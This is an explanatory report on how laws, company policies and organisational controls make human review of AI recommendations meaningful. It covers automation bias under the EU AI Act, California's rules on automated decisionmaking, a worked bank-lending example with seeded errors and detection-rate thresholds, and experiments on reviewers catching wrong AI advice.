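A&O Shearman describes the result as an obligation of means, a binding duty to make an effort but not to achieve a particular outcome. An employer could probably meet it by providing a suitable course on a tool's typical faults, without checking afterwards whether anyone could spot one. Article 26(2) will also require people who oversee high-risk systems to have the necessary competence, not just to have had help in developing it.

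### Awareness of automation bias, but not its causes

Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 14 may be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The European Parliament, citing experiments, had warned that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgement, and called for safer design and proper training to overcome this. The final Act kept the term "automation bias" but dropped the explanation. It requires providers to make it possible for people to be aware of the bias, but does not directly require anyone to reduce it.

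Their main objection is that the Act puts this duty on a party that controls only some of the causes. Psychologists link automation bias to screen design, tiredness, workload, task difficulty, training and whether people must answer for results. A provider controls the design and the instructions, while a deployer controls most of the rest. Yet only the provider's article mentions automation bias. If Nevada were in the EU, the maker of its tool could print a warning about over-reliance at the top of every draft, but this would not help a referee whose manager expected him to finish each review in three minutes.

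Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will treat the duty as a simple notice requirement. They argue for a stricter reading, under which providers should have to take measures that make automation bias less likely, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They also argue that deployers should share the duty through Article 26(2). This is a reasonable interpretation of "effective", but the text does not require it, and courts will have few chances to rule on it before the duties apply.

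Even on the stricter reading, a regulator would struggle to prove a breach. Awareness is a state of mind, and one wrong decision does not establish automation bias, because the referee might have made the same mistake unaided. Re-creating the working conditions in an experiment would be slow and expensive. The two scholars think expert testimony is more practical. A psychologist could examine what the organisation told its reviewers, or check time stamps for signs of inattention.

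People may also disagree about what the right decision was. Suppose a provider promises that its hiring tool will select every group at a rate at least 80 per cent of the most successful group's. The tool picks three of ten women and four of ten men for interview, so the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's. The reviewer could see this as unfair, or as too small a difference to mean much. EU discrimination law depends heavily on context, so the provider's threshold would not settle the matter. Disagreement is less of a problem when an error is plain, such as a citation of a repealed law. An organisation could plant such errors to measure how many its reviewers catch.

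Naming only automation bias may also lead reviewers to trust AI too little. To protect itself, a provider could design its system to cast doubt on its own recommendations, and reviewers might then reject good ones. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the legislature may have preferred this kind of mistake because it at least leaves power with people. But that does not help the person who loses a correct decision. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people's main problem was overconfidence in their own judgement, which a warning about automation bias could have made worse.

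For these reasons, Laux and Ruschemeier would leave the details to harmonised standards, the technical specifications that European standards bodies write to help companies comply with the Act. They propose that a standard on oversight refer to current research on how people work with AI, covering all the relevant biases. The causes of poor review differ between a hospital and a bank, and research findings change faster than legislation. The most demanding version of the standard would have organisations test each oversight arrangement for automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect little willingness to bear the cost and suggest a checklist verified by psychologists instead.

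The two scholars acknowledge that standards have drawbacks. Industry may dominate the drafting. Product safety rules also assume that experts can measure harm and set an acceptable level of it, which is an awkward way to protect a person's rights. The scholars chose standards partly because they thought the EU was unlikely to amend the Act soon. The EU did amend the Act a year later. It left Article 14 unchanged but postponed the duties, partly because the standards were late.

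### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the British version of Article 22 with a new test, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When judging whether involvement is meaningful, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour). The Act does not define the phrase further, but it lets ministers specify by regulation what does and does not count as meaningful involvement.

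It also now lets an organisation automate a significant decision in most cases, provided that the organisation informs the person, hears their objections and lets them contest the outcome and have a human intervene. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. An organisation therefore gains less by showing meaningful human involvement than it would under the EU's Article 22, because it mainly avoids these safeguards rather than a general prohibition.

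The ICO's guidance on AI and data protection, which predates the Act, is more specific about the reviewer's work. Reviewers should weigh the recommendation, consider all the input data and other factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. If the same standard applied to the Home Office's summaries of asylum interviews, a caseworker would have to read the transcript as well as the summary, so the summaries would save less time.

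### California's test of human involvement

California has the most explicit test of when technology replaces human decision-making. In 2025, the California Privacy Protection Agency finalised rules for businesses that use "automated decisionmaking technology" for significant decisions about people. The rules apply to technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it, which means that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement.

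California's rules on automated decisionmaking set three requirements for human involvement. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* quotes wording that requires the reviewer to know how to interpret and use the output, and to review and analyse it together with any other relevant information. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* explains that the reviewer must also have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

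Unlike Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, this test requires the reviewer to do something in every case. A referee who signed the cook's denial without reading it would fail, however well the department had trained him. One who spent three minutes on the draft might pass if he compared it with what he remembered of the hearing. A colleague who had only the draft would have to look at the exhibits, because they include the text message, which is relevant information.

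The test sets no minimum review time and leaves open whether the reviewer should form a view before seeing the output. It also depends on someone recognising which other information is relevant. A recruiter who checks the CVs of applicants shortlisted by a tool may pass the test for those applicants. But no person was involved in leaving the others off the shortlist, which may also count as a significant decision.

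### Dismissing workers

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, which regulates the use of automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers and takes effect on 1 July 2027. He had vetoed an earlier bill in October 2025 because he considered it overly broad (Bloomberg Law, *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline*, 2025). SB 947's sponsor claimed in a press release that it would be the first law of its kind in the United States (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, 2026).

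The law covers tools that assist a human decision as well as those that replace one. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), a page on a legislation-tracking site, forbids an employer to rely "solely" on such a tool when it disciplines or dismisses someone. An employer that relies "primarily" on the tool's output must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If that person cannot do so, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer must not use the output.

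Unlike a person who only has to review an output, one who has to corroborate it needs a reason to agree, not just no reason to object. But that reason may come from the same data that produced the output. Suppose a system recommends that a warehouse dismiss a worker because her scanner was idle for 40 minutes a day. A manager checks the scanner log, finds the gaps and confirms the recommendation. The log does not show that the conveyor belt kept breaking down. A witness interview might have revealed this. The law lists interviews, personnel files and supervisors' evaluations as possible evidence, but does not require the manager to use any of them.

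An earlier version of SB 947 would have dealt with this better. It required a human reviewer to carry out an "independent investigation" and compile supporting information, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Lawmakers removed that requirement before the bill passed. They also dropped workers' right to sue for damages, and replaced workers' access to 12 months of their own data with a description of that data, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show.

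The law does not define "primarily", so an employer could say that a score was one of several considerations and would then not have to corroborate it or notify the worker. The enforcement provisions partly close this gap. Once someone has shown that an employer used an automated system to make the decision, the employer has to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This is an advantage over Article 22 of the GDPR, under which an outsider can rarely show how a decision was made. However, a worker first has to find out that the employer used a system, and only an employer that admits to relying primarily on one has to tell her.

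The notice must state that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, and give a human contact, but it need not describe the evidence the reviewer used. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. For a large employer, the penalty may cost less than thoroughly investigating each proposed dismissal, although a court case can also lead to injunctions, punitive damages and legal fees.

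### Refusing medical care

Health insurers often refuse to pay for treatment because they judge it not medically necessary. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues make these refusals. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. An AI system may not itself deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. An Arizona law passed in 2025 requires an insurer's medical director to review such denials personally and exercise independent medical judgement.

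SB 1120 requires reviewers to have a professional qualification, which the general tests do not. It also focuses review on refusals, so an insurer can still let software approve claims. That makes sense if wrongly refusing care is much worse than wrongly paying for it. But requiring a licence does not prevent a doctor from signing hundreds of refusals a day without reading each patient's file.

### What AI companies require of their customers

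AI companies impose advisory-only rules by contract. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without "human review". These areas include employment, housing, credit, insurance, medicine, migration, law enforcement and essential government services. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, revised in December 2024, bars automated decisions without "human supervision" in high-risk areas if they materially harm people's rights.

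Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set stricter conditions in its September 2025 policy. For uses such as legal, medical, financial and employment advice, a "qualified professional" must review the content or decision before the customer issues it, and the customer must disclose that it used AI. These conditions apply only to output that reaches consumers, not to dealings between businesses.

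The differences in wording affect how much human involvement each company requires. Google's phrase could allow a system to act by itself while a supervisor only monitors it, which would not be advisory-only. Nevada, whose appeals tool comes from Google, goes further by requiring a referee to sign every decision. OpenAI's "human review" need not involve an expert. Anthropic's condition specifies the reviewer's qualification and when the review must happen, so it requires a human in the loop, but it does not specify how thorough the review must be.

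A company can suspend a customer that breaks its terms, but little is publicly known about how often any of the three enforces these clauses. Enforcement would be hard because the company can see the requests that reach its model but not what the customer's staff do with the answers. The people affected by the decisions generally cannot enforce the contract either, because they are not parties to it. These terms are therefore better evidence of where the companies place responsibility than of how their customers work.

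### Why organisations call a system advisory

If a law regulates only decisions made without human involvement, an organisation can avoid the law by involving a person, as California's privacy rules make explicit. Littler, a law firm that represents employers, advises that they can take a tool out of the rules entirely by ensuring meaningful human involvement. An article in the National Law Review describes the exception as a way to avoid "burdensome compliance activities", which include giving people notice before using the technology and, in some cases, letting them opt out.

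That incentive can be useful. If a business can qualify for the exemption only by training reviewers, giving them authority and having them analyse each case, the incentive serves the rule's purpose. It does harm if a token review is enough in practice, because the applicant then gets neither the protections that apply to automated decisions nor a reviewer who might change the outcome. Green's warning that human oversight can shield a bad system from scrutiny applies especially here, because the reviewer's presence removes the legal duties that might have exposed the system's faults.

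An earlier draft of California's rules, written by the state's privacy regulator, the CPPA, also covered technology whose output was "a key factor" in a human's decision. Under that wording, an employer whose recruiter relied heavily on an AI ranking would still have had duties towards applicants. Manatt points out that Colorado's privacy law covers processing that is solely automated, processing that a human reviews, and processing in which a human is more closely involved. Broader coverage removes most of the benefit of calling a system advisory, but it also places duties on organisations whose staff think for themselves and use AI as only one source among others.

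The AI Act has a similar gap. Article 6(3) exempts some systems from the high-risk rules if they pose no significant risk, which the provider assesses itself before launch. One ground for exemption covers systems not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on a system whatever its provider intended, and that no regulator checks the provider's assessment in advance. An exempt system also falls outside Article 14, so the duty to make users aware of automation bias doesn't apply. Laux and Ruschemeier would require providers to consider that duty before claiming the exemption. The gap is limited because a listed system that profiles individuals always counts as high-risk, and much of the software that scores job applicants or borrowers does such profiling.

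Regulators can discourage false claims by requiring organisations to prove what they say. SB 947 does this once a worker has shown that her employer used an automated system, and the SCHUFA judgment lets a court consider more than the job title of the person who signed. But documents can satisfy a regulator without improving a review. Spatola argues that policymakers usually check whether an agency disclosed its system, assessed its effects and left someone able to intervene, but not whether that person was in a position to examine the output. A training certificate and a written power to override would satisfy the usual checks without showing that the reviewer was in that position.

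None of the six sets of rules in the table requires reviewers to catch a minimum share of errors. Two insurers with equally qualified doctors and identical paperwork could therefore differ widely in how many wrong refusals their doctors catch.

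## How organisations build an advisory-only rule into the work

A bank can write an advisory-only rule in one sentence: the AI recommends, and a loan officer decides. The rule leaves open how many applications the officer gets each day, what he sees on his screen and whether the software could send a refusal without him. Those details determine whether his review can change an outcome.

Suppose a baker asks the bank for $60,000 to buy a second oven. An AI system reads her application, accounts and credit file, and recommends refusing the loan because her takings halved last spring. Her papers include a letter explaining that roadworks had closed her street. The bank, its limits and its targets are imaginary, but it could take many of its controls from guidance published by regulators and governments. Hurried staff can bypass most of these controls, and all of them have drawbacks.

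### Before the system goes live

The bank first lists each step of a loan application where it may use the AI. The Australian Government's *Guidance for AI adoption* recommends assessing every use of a tool separately, because the same tool can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another. The bank then sorts the steps by how much harm an error could do and how easily the bank could undo it.

| Step | Result of an error | Can the bank undo it? | What the AI may do |
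|---|---|---|---|
| Check that the papers are complete | A few days' delay | Easily | Ask the applicant for missing papers |
| Order the queue | A decision that comes too late | Not once a deadline has passed | Suggest an order |
| Summarise the accounts | A decision based on incomplete facts | Only if someone notices | Draft the summary |
| Approve or refuse the loan | A lost opportunity, or a debt the owner cannot repay | With difficulty | Recommend, with reasons |
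| Report suspected fraud | Other lenders may turn the applicant away | Rarely in full | Flag the file for two officers |

In its guidance for regulators, New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation similarly considers AI most suitable for lower-risk work, such as checking applications for completeness and flagging inconsistencies, and wants authorised people to decide on licences and enforcement. It also considers AI suitable for triage (sorting applications by risk). That seems too relaxed for the baker, because triage could delay the application and the supplier may hold the oven's price for only two weeks. The bank therefore caps how long any application can wait, wherever the AI places it in the queue.

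Two people answer for each kind of decision. The loan officer is the decision-maker of record for the baker's application. A manager, the system owner, answers for the tool's error rate, its updates and whether the bank should keep using it. Without a system owner, the officer would take the blame for faults he has no power to fix. The Australian guidance advises organisations to define the skills and authority each accountable person needs and give them the resources to do the job. It also recommends a register of AI systems that lists the accountable people, the system's purpose and limits, its test results and the dates of reviews. Before launch, the accountable person authorises the system in writing and explains why the test results justify it.

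The ICO's *Policies and procedures*, part of its guidance on explaining AI-assisted decisions, distinguishes the rules from how staff carry them out. The policy names an owner, and the procedure sets out which checks the owner makes, how often, and how to record them. A bank that buys its system from a vendor is still responsible for the decisions made with it. The ICO also advises organisations to consult staff while drafting, which is an easy way to find out if a planned check would take more time than staff have.

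This preparation delays the launch, and the register soon goes out of date if nobody records the vendor's updates. Staff can also bypass the process. An officer might paste the baker's accounts into a public chatbot, or a team might call a recommendation a "summary" so that lighter rules apply. The bank can make relabelling pointless by classifying a tool according to what the officer reads before he decides.

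### Making the software enforce the rule

The AI gets its own account in the bank's loan system. It can write drafts, but only loan officers can enter anything in the decision field. A separate service sends letters and payments only after a named officer has confirmed the decision with their own credentials, such as a password and a security key. After every update, an engineer logs in as the AI and tries to enter a decision. If the attempt succeeds, the system is not enforcing the bank's advisory-only policy.

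Errors in permissions can disrupt services. In December 2025 a fault disrupted a service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, and the Financial Times linked the disruption to an AI coding tool. In a reply reported by GeekWire, Amazon blamed a "misconfigured role", meaning a mistake in the access controls, and argued that any developer tool could have caused the same problem. If Amazon is right, the fault lay in the kind of setting that the bank's rule relies on. According to The Stack, Amazon then introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", which is access to live systems. Amazon did not specify who counted as a peer, or whether the review covered access for AI agents.

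For each application, the bank logs the AI's recommendation, the documents and screens the officer saw, his decision, his reasons and the time of each step. If the baker's refusal turned out to be wrong and the log showed only the recommendation and the decision, the bank could not tell whether the officer had ignored the letter about the roadworks or had never been shown it. The Australian Government's *Accountability* likewise asks the government's own agencies to consider what record they will keep of a decision-maker's reasoning wherever the decision calls for judgement.

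Storing all this costs money, and officers may resent the surveillance. Some will open every document for a second just to make their record look good. The log can therefore show whether an officer opened the letter, but not whether he read it.

A bulk approval button, a common feature of office software, would defeat these controls by letting an officer select 60 applications and release them all with one credential. The log would still show a named person and a valid confirmation for each application, and only the identical times would reveal what he had done. The bank therefore removes the button, although this slows down simple cases. An officer could still write a small program to click for him or lend his password to an assistant, so the system owner also checks for decisions at impossibly regular intervals and for simultaneous logins to the same account.

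If the software pre-fills the decision field with the AI's recommendation, the officer opens the file to find "refuse" already entered and only has to press Enter. Filling in a blank field takes him a few seconds longer per case. The EDPS warns that even the colours on a screen can push people towards accepting an output hastily, so the bank makes the "approve" and "refuse" buttons look the same whichever one the AI recommends.

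The most damaging feature is a timeout that automatically issues the AI's recommendation if the officer has not acted within 48 hours. It turns the officer from a decision-maker into a monitor, though managers may want it because it keeps the bank within its promised response times. Overdue applications should go to another officer, and the bank should send nothing out until someone decides. That will create a backlog in holiday periods. Officers who are short of time may then refuse applications just to meet the deadline and invite the applicants to reapply, so the bank tracks how many refused applicants do so within a month.

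### Designing the review

#### Judging before seeing the advice

For work that is not urgent, the EDPS suggests that people make a provisional decision before they see the AI's recommendation, partly because this helps to reveal automation bias. If the officer's provisional decision was "approve, takings fell because of roadworks" and he switched to "refuse" after seeing the recommendation, his team leader can ask what changed his mind.

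The main drawback is that the officer can no longer use the AI's summary to get through the file faster. To save time, he might enter "approve" as his provisional decision on every application and then copy whatever the AI recommends. His provisional decisions would then all be the same, which would expose him.

If a bank cannot ask officers on every application for a provisional decision before they see the AI's recommendation, it should choose the applications by loan size or at random. If it asked only where the AI recommended refusal, officers would soon work out what the request meant.

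#### Evidence and reasons

The officer needs the accounts and letters themselves, and each statement in the AI's draft should link to the page it came from. Links don't show what the draft left out, so the bank's screen also lists every document the draft does not cite, which would include the letter about the roadworks. Reading the uncited documents takes time and most of them won't matter, so officers will be tempted to stop looking.

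The EDPS also wants systems to detect cases they cannot handle, such as an application where the income records conflict with the declared income, and alert a person. At the bank, an officer already handles every case, so the alert mainly helps by showing which cases need more time. However, officers may become less careful when no alert appears.

Officers give reasons for accepting a recommendation as well as for rejecting one. Privacy International reported that the Home Office's IPIC tool required reasons only for rejections. The bank asks for two sentences in either case, including at least one fact from the applicant's documents. At a minute and a half per application, this takes an hour on a day with 40 applications.

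An officer can most easily get round this by pasting in the AI's reasons. Software can detect copied text, but the officer could ask a chatbot to reword it. The Ministry for Regulation's standard is that reviewers should be able to explain and defend a decision independently of what the AI suggested, which is harder to fake. Each week a team leader could pick two of an officer's recent decisions and ask him to talk through them with the applicant's documents but without the AI's draft.

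#### Caseload

None of this works if the officer has too little time. In an eight-hour day without breaks, an officer with 500 applications to review has about 58 seconds for each, barely enough to read the baker's letter. With 40 applications, he has 12 minutes for each. A bank that receives 400 applications a day needs one officer at the faster pace and ten at the slower one, so giving officers time to read each file costs nine more salaries.

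The EDPS asks organisations to allow enough time but gives no figure, because the time needed depends on the judgement involved. Confirming that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than deciding whether the driver broke the law. The bank can find its own figure by timing experienced officers as they properly decide a sample of old applications.

A daily limit on cases is better than a minimum time per case. In an eight-hour day, an officer who spends 4 minutes on each of 30 simple applications has 36 minutes left for each of ten difficult ones. If the software made him spend 12 minutes on every file, he would leave the simple ones open while he did something else, and the difficult ones would get less attention. Managers can get around a daily limit by counting a case as "pre-checked" and leaving it out of the total, but the log would show how many decisions each officer had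 really signed.

#### Second review

For the most serious outcomes, such as reporting the baker for fraud, a second officer reviews the case. The EDPS describes two versions of this "four-eyes" principle. Either the second officer checks the first one's decision, or each judges the case without knowing what the other decided. Checking in sequence allows more reflection, but separate judgements prevent the second officer from following the first.

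If one application in eight needs a second review, an officer who could handle 40 a day will get through only about 36 of his own, because he also has to check his colleagues' cases. Two officers who always work together may start approving each other's decisions out of courtesy, and each may take less care because the other will look too. Pairing officers at random makes courtesy approvals less likely, and having both commit to a decision before they see each other's helps keep them careful.

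#### Authority to disagree

An officer can override the AI without a manager's permission, and his bonus does not depend on how often he agrees with it or how fast he works. As the EDPS points out, people use their authority to override only if they do not fear the consequences. The bank will have to accept some bad overrides, and an officer could abuse this freedom to approve a friend's loan. When the bank checks for this, it should sample overrides and acceptances at the same rate, so that officers do not learn that disagreeing with the AI attracts attention.

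Protection from managers may not be enough. The EDPS cites an experiment with 1,400 professionals in which staff making hiring and lending decisions tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. The officer's freedom helps the baker only if the officer regards a wrongful refusal as a serious mistake, so the bank has to treat it as one when judging his work.

### Amazon's reported sign-off rule

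Software companies also have to decide who should check AI-assisted work. In March 2026 Amazon's website and shopping app went down for nearly six hours. Dave Treadwell, Amazon's senior vice-president of e-commerce services, wrote to staff about the site's recent problems. He added in a briefing note that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted changes, according to the Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*.

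That article is the best public source for the rule. Other outlets, including The Decoder in *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, covered the rule but relied on the same reporting.

In a public statement, Amazon called reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools false. It said that none of the recent incidents had involved AI-written code and only one had involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

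*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts this denial with the leaked documents. An early version of a document for Treadwell's meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. The Financial Times had seen both versions. Internal documents also described broader measures. NDTV's *Amazon announces a 90-day code safety reset across critical engineering systems*, summarising a Business Insider report, quotes Treadwell's plan for temporary "controlled friction" when engineers change about 335 systems that directly affect customers.

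The briefing note may have described a plan that Amazon dropped, or a practice that some teams already followed. Either would explain part of the conflict, but it remains unclear whether the sign-off rule ever took effect as reported. Amazon said that it had updated its internal guidance after the wiki incident. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company also told engineers that using more AI does not necessarily mean doing better work. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) adds that Amazon's revised role guidelines emphasise results for customers over how much AI engineers use. This change in how Amazon judges its engineers may remove one reason for them to accept AI output uncritically, but it does not show whether senior colleagues catch their mistakes.

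As reported, the rule has a loophole, since an engineer can avoid it by not mentioning that he used AI. It also takes up senior engineers' time. AI tools have let Amazon's engineers ship more code, which according to NDTV has caused problems for the usual review processes. Roytburg reports that the company also cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026. If the number of changes grows faster than the number of senior engineers, each change gets less attention.

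A signature might not have prevented the wiki incident either. A person was already involved, and he trusted the advice. A senior engineer who checked only his proposed change would not have seen the outdated page behind it. She would also have had to ask where the advice came from, just as the loan officer needs the baker's letter as well as the summary. Amazon denies introducing the rule, so there are no results to judge it by. The bank can avoid that uncertainty by testing its own reviewers.

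### Testing the reviewers

#### Blind re-review

Each month a computer picks a random sample of finished applications. An experienced officer from another branch decides each one again from the original documents, without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first officer's decision. If the two officers disagree, a third reviews the case, because a disagreement does not show who was wrong. The bank uses the results to estimate the AI's error rate, the detection rate and the false override rate.

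Repayment records cannot replace this because they cover only approved loans. They eventually show which of those loans went bad, but they never show wrongful refusals like the baker's.

Suppose ten officers decide 8,000 applications a month and the bank re-reviews 200 of them. At 12 minutes each, the re-reviews take 40 hours. If the AI is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the bank will have only about 20 wrong recommendations in the sample from which to calculate the detection rate.

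The EDPS warns against relying on samples instead of reviewing each case, because reviewers then find mistakes only after the decisions have taken effect, and people whose cases aren't sampled get no protection. The lack of protection matters less at the bank, which uses its sample to test a review that every applicant has already had. But the bank still finds mistakes late, and it has to reopen the baker's application if it finds that the refusal was wrong. The EDPS also suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. The bank should keep those extra cases separate from the random sample, or the AI's overall error rate will look worse than it is.

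Applicants can reveal further mistakes. In its refusal letter, the bank gives the main reason and asks what it may have missed, so the baker can reply that roadworks explain the fall in her takings. Reading the replies takes time, and the people who reply are not a random sample, but they know things about their businesses that no reviewer would think to check.

#### Seeded errors

The bank can create more wrong recommendations to test with, using a method modelled on security screening. The EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, which inserts realistic but fictional threats at unpredictable times into the X-ray images that screeners are examining. Screeners learn immediately whether they caught or missed each threat.

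A loan application is harder to fake safely, because a decision on it triggers letters, payments and reports to credit agencies. The bank invents the business, the owner and the credit file, so no search involves a real person's record. The fictional owner has no working address or bank account. The bank never changes the recommendation on a live application, because a real applicant would suffer if the officer missed the error.

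The release service also holds a hidden list of seeded applications, which the officers cannot see, and checks it before sending anything out. If the service cannot read the list, it sends nothing. Each evening someone outside the lending team confirms that all the seeded applications have stayed inside the bank, and removes them from the loan statistics and any data the vendor might use to train the AI.

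The seeded errors should resemble the AI's real errors, which the bank knows from re-reviews and complaints. One draft might count the same account twice, and another might overlook a letter that explains a bad season. If every seeded error is obvious, such as a small bakery with a turnover in the billions, the detection rate will be high but won't show whether officers catch realistic errors. The bank also adds fictional applications with correct recommendations, because otherwise an officer could get a perfect detection rate by rejecting everything.

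Twenty seeded errors a month take each officer four hours to review, and someone has to write them. Officers may learn to recognise the fictional files and warn each other, perhaps because the businesses have no history with the branch. The bank therefore gives some of these businesses a history and uses each file only for a short time. It tells staff that it seeds errors but not where.

The seeded errors can also change how carefully officers check. An officer who handles 800 applications a month will barely notice 20 more wrong recommendations if the AI already makes 80. If it makes only 8, the seeded errors more than triple the total. He may then check more carefully than he would without the test, which would make the measured detection rate too high.

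### How much a test result proves

Suppose an officer catches 12 of his 20 seeded errors. His detection rate is 60 per cent, but with so few cases luck plays a large part. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of true detection rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. If he caught a share p of n seeded errors, the Wilson method puts the ends of the interval at

(p ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

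where z is 1.96. For 12 out of 20, the interval runs from about 39 to 78 per cent. The officer may be missing most errors or catching more than three-quarters of them, so it would be unfair to discipline him for this result and unwise to be reassured by it.

If the ten officers together catch 120 of 200, the rate is still 60 per cent, but the interval narrows to about 53 to 67 per cent. That is precise enough to judge the bank's review as a whole, but individual officers may still differ widely. Five officers who each caught 18 of 20 and five who each caught 6 would produce the same total. If a gap like that persists for several months, the bank should look at the weaker group's caseload and training. If everyone misses the same kind of error, the screen is a more likely cause.

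### When to suspend the system

The Australian guidance advises organisations to define why they might shut a system down, when to intervene and who should oversee it. The bank does this before launch, when no one has a bad result to justify. It decides that its officers must catch at least 70 per cent of seeded errors. If the AI is wrong 10 per cent of the time, officers who just meet that standard would miss 30 wrong recommendations in every 1,000 applications.

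| 95% interval for the detection rate | Example | What the bank does |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely above 70% | 160 of 200 caught (74–85%) | Continues as before |
| Includes 70% | 12 of 20 caught (39–78%) | Adds a second review of every refusal and seeds more errors |
| Entirely below 70% | 120 of 200 caught (53–67%) | Suspends the AI's recommendations |

The second and third examples have the same detection rate but lead to different actions, because only the larger test shows that the officers fall short. If the result is still unclear after 200 seeded errors, the second review of refusals stays in place, because the bank should not be able to drop a safeguard without knowing whether it needs it.

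The bank also limits the false override rate to 5 per cent. This leaves some margin, because the break-even rate is about 7.8 per cent when the error rate is 10 per cent and the detection rate is 70 per cent.

Suspension is immediate, whatever the test results, if a decision goes out without an officer's credential or a seeded application reaches someone outside the bank. A major update to the AI requires a new round of tests, because officers who have learned to spot the old version's mistakes may miss the new version's.

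A manager with lending targets has reasons to keep the system running, and could lower the 70 per cent minimum after a bad month or quietly drop the seeded errors that officers find hardest. The bank therefore gives its risk department, which has no lending targets, the power to suspend the system, and lets only the board change the minimum. Publishing the results would make such changes harder to hide. The EDPS describes a proposal by Johann Laux, a critic of the AI Act's wording on automation bias, for institutions to share the results of tests on their human oversight.

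Suspension is a credible threat only if the bank can work without the AI. The Australian guidance tells organisations to maintain alternative ways of carrying out critical functions. To do this without a long backlog, the bank needs enough officers who can still decide an application from the papers alone. Airlines face a similar problem with autopilots and encourage pilots to fly by hand now and then, as the column in The Straits Times points out.

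The bank could give each officer two applications a day, chosen at random, with no AI summary or recommendation. These would take longer than the rest, but they would keep officers in practice. They would also let the bank compare decisions made with and without the AI, which seeded errors could not do. If blind re-review found that officers made no more mistakes on these applications than on the others, the AI would be saving time without improving the decisions.

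## Experiments on whether reviewers catch wrong advice

In experiments, researchers can test whether reviewers tell right advice from wrong by comparing the detection rate (the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers override) with the false override rate (the share of right ones they override). If a reviewer overrides 40 per cent of each, her overrides are unrelated to whether the advice is right.

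### Pricing used cars

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 adults in Germany and Austria whether the prices in used-car adverts were reasonable or too high. The participants had all bought or assessed used cars, but none worked in the trade. Each judged 16 adverts with advice from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model. Three car experts had decided the right answers, and the researchers selected adverts so that a quarter of the advice was wrong.

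Participants overrode 30.5 per cent of the recommendations. Overrides of wrong advice made up 9.7 per cent of all decisions, and overrides of right advice made up 20.8 per cent. Since 25 per cent of the recommendations were wrong, participants overrode about 39 per cent of the wrong ones (the detection rate, 9.7/25) and about 28 per cent of the right ones (the false override rate, 20.8/75).

Participants could tell right advice from wrong to some extent, but not well enough to improve on the AI's accuracy. In every 1,000 decisions, they corrected 97 of the AI's 250 mistakes but introduced 208 of their own, which left 361 wrong decisions. To match the AI's accuracy while correcting the same number of mistakes, they would have had to override less than about 13 per cent of its correct advice. The experiment had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether participants did better with the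 advice than they would have alone. They also earned the same £2.50 however well they did, and never learned which answers were right.

The researchers also tested four screen designs. The simplest showed only the AI's overall verdict. Others added a written explanation, or two more AI verdicts, one based only on the photographs and the other only on the car's specifications.

| What participants saw | Detection rate | False override rate | Correct decisions |
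|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 44% | 32% | 62% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 36% | 28% | 63% |
| Overall verdict with an explanation | 40% | 28% | 64% |
| All three verdicts, each with an explanation | 35% | 23% | 67% |

Participants who saw the screen with the most information made the most correct decisions but caught the fewest errors in the advice. They accepted more of the advice, both right and wrong, and most of it was right. A manager who looked only at accuracy would mistakenly conclude that the extra information had made them better reviewers.

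Showing participants the separate verdicts cut the detection rate from 37.5 to 25 per cent when the verdicts agreed, and made almost no difference to either rate when they conflicted. Participants apparently took agreement as confirmation, but the researchers had arranged the adverts so that the advice was wrong a quarter of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice.

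### Professionals who accept wrong advice

Trained staff might do better than car buyers. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

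Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did so 82.3 and 45.5 per cent of the time. At these rates, if 30 per cent of suggestions are wrong, as in the last 40 cases, inexperienced readers would get about 62 per cent of ratings right and very experienced readers about 71 per cent. Copying every suggestion would give 70 per cent, so even the best group would barely improve on the advice.

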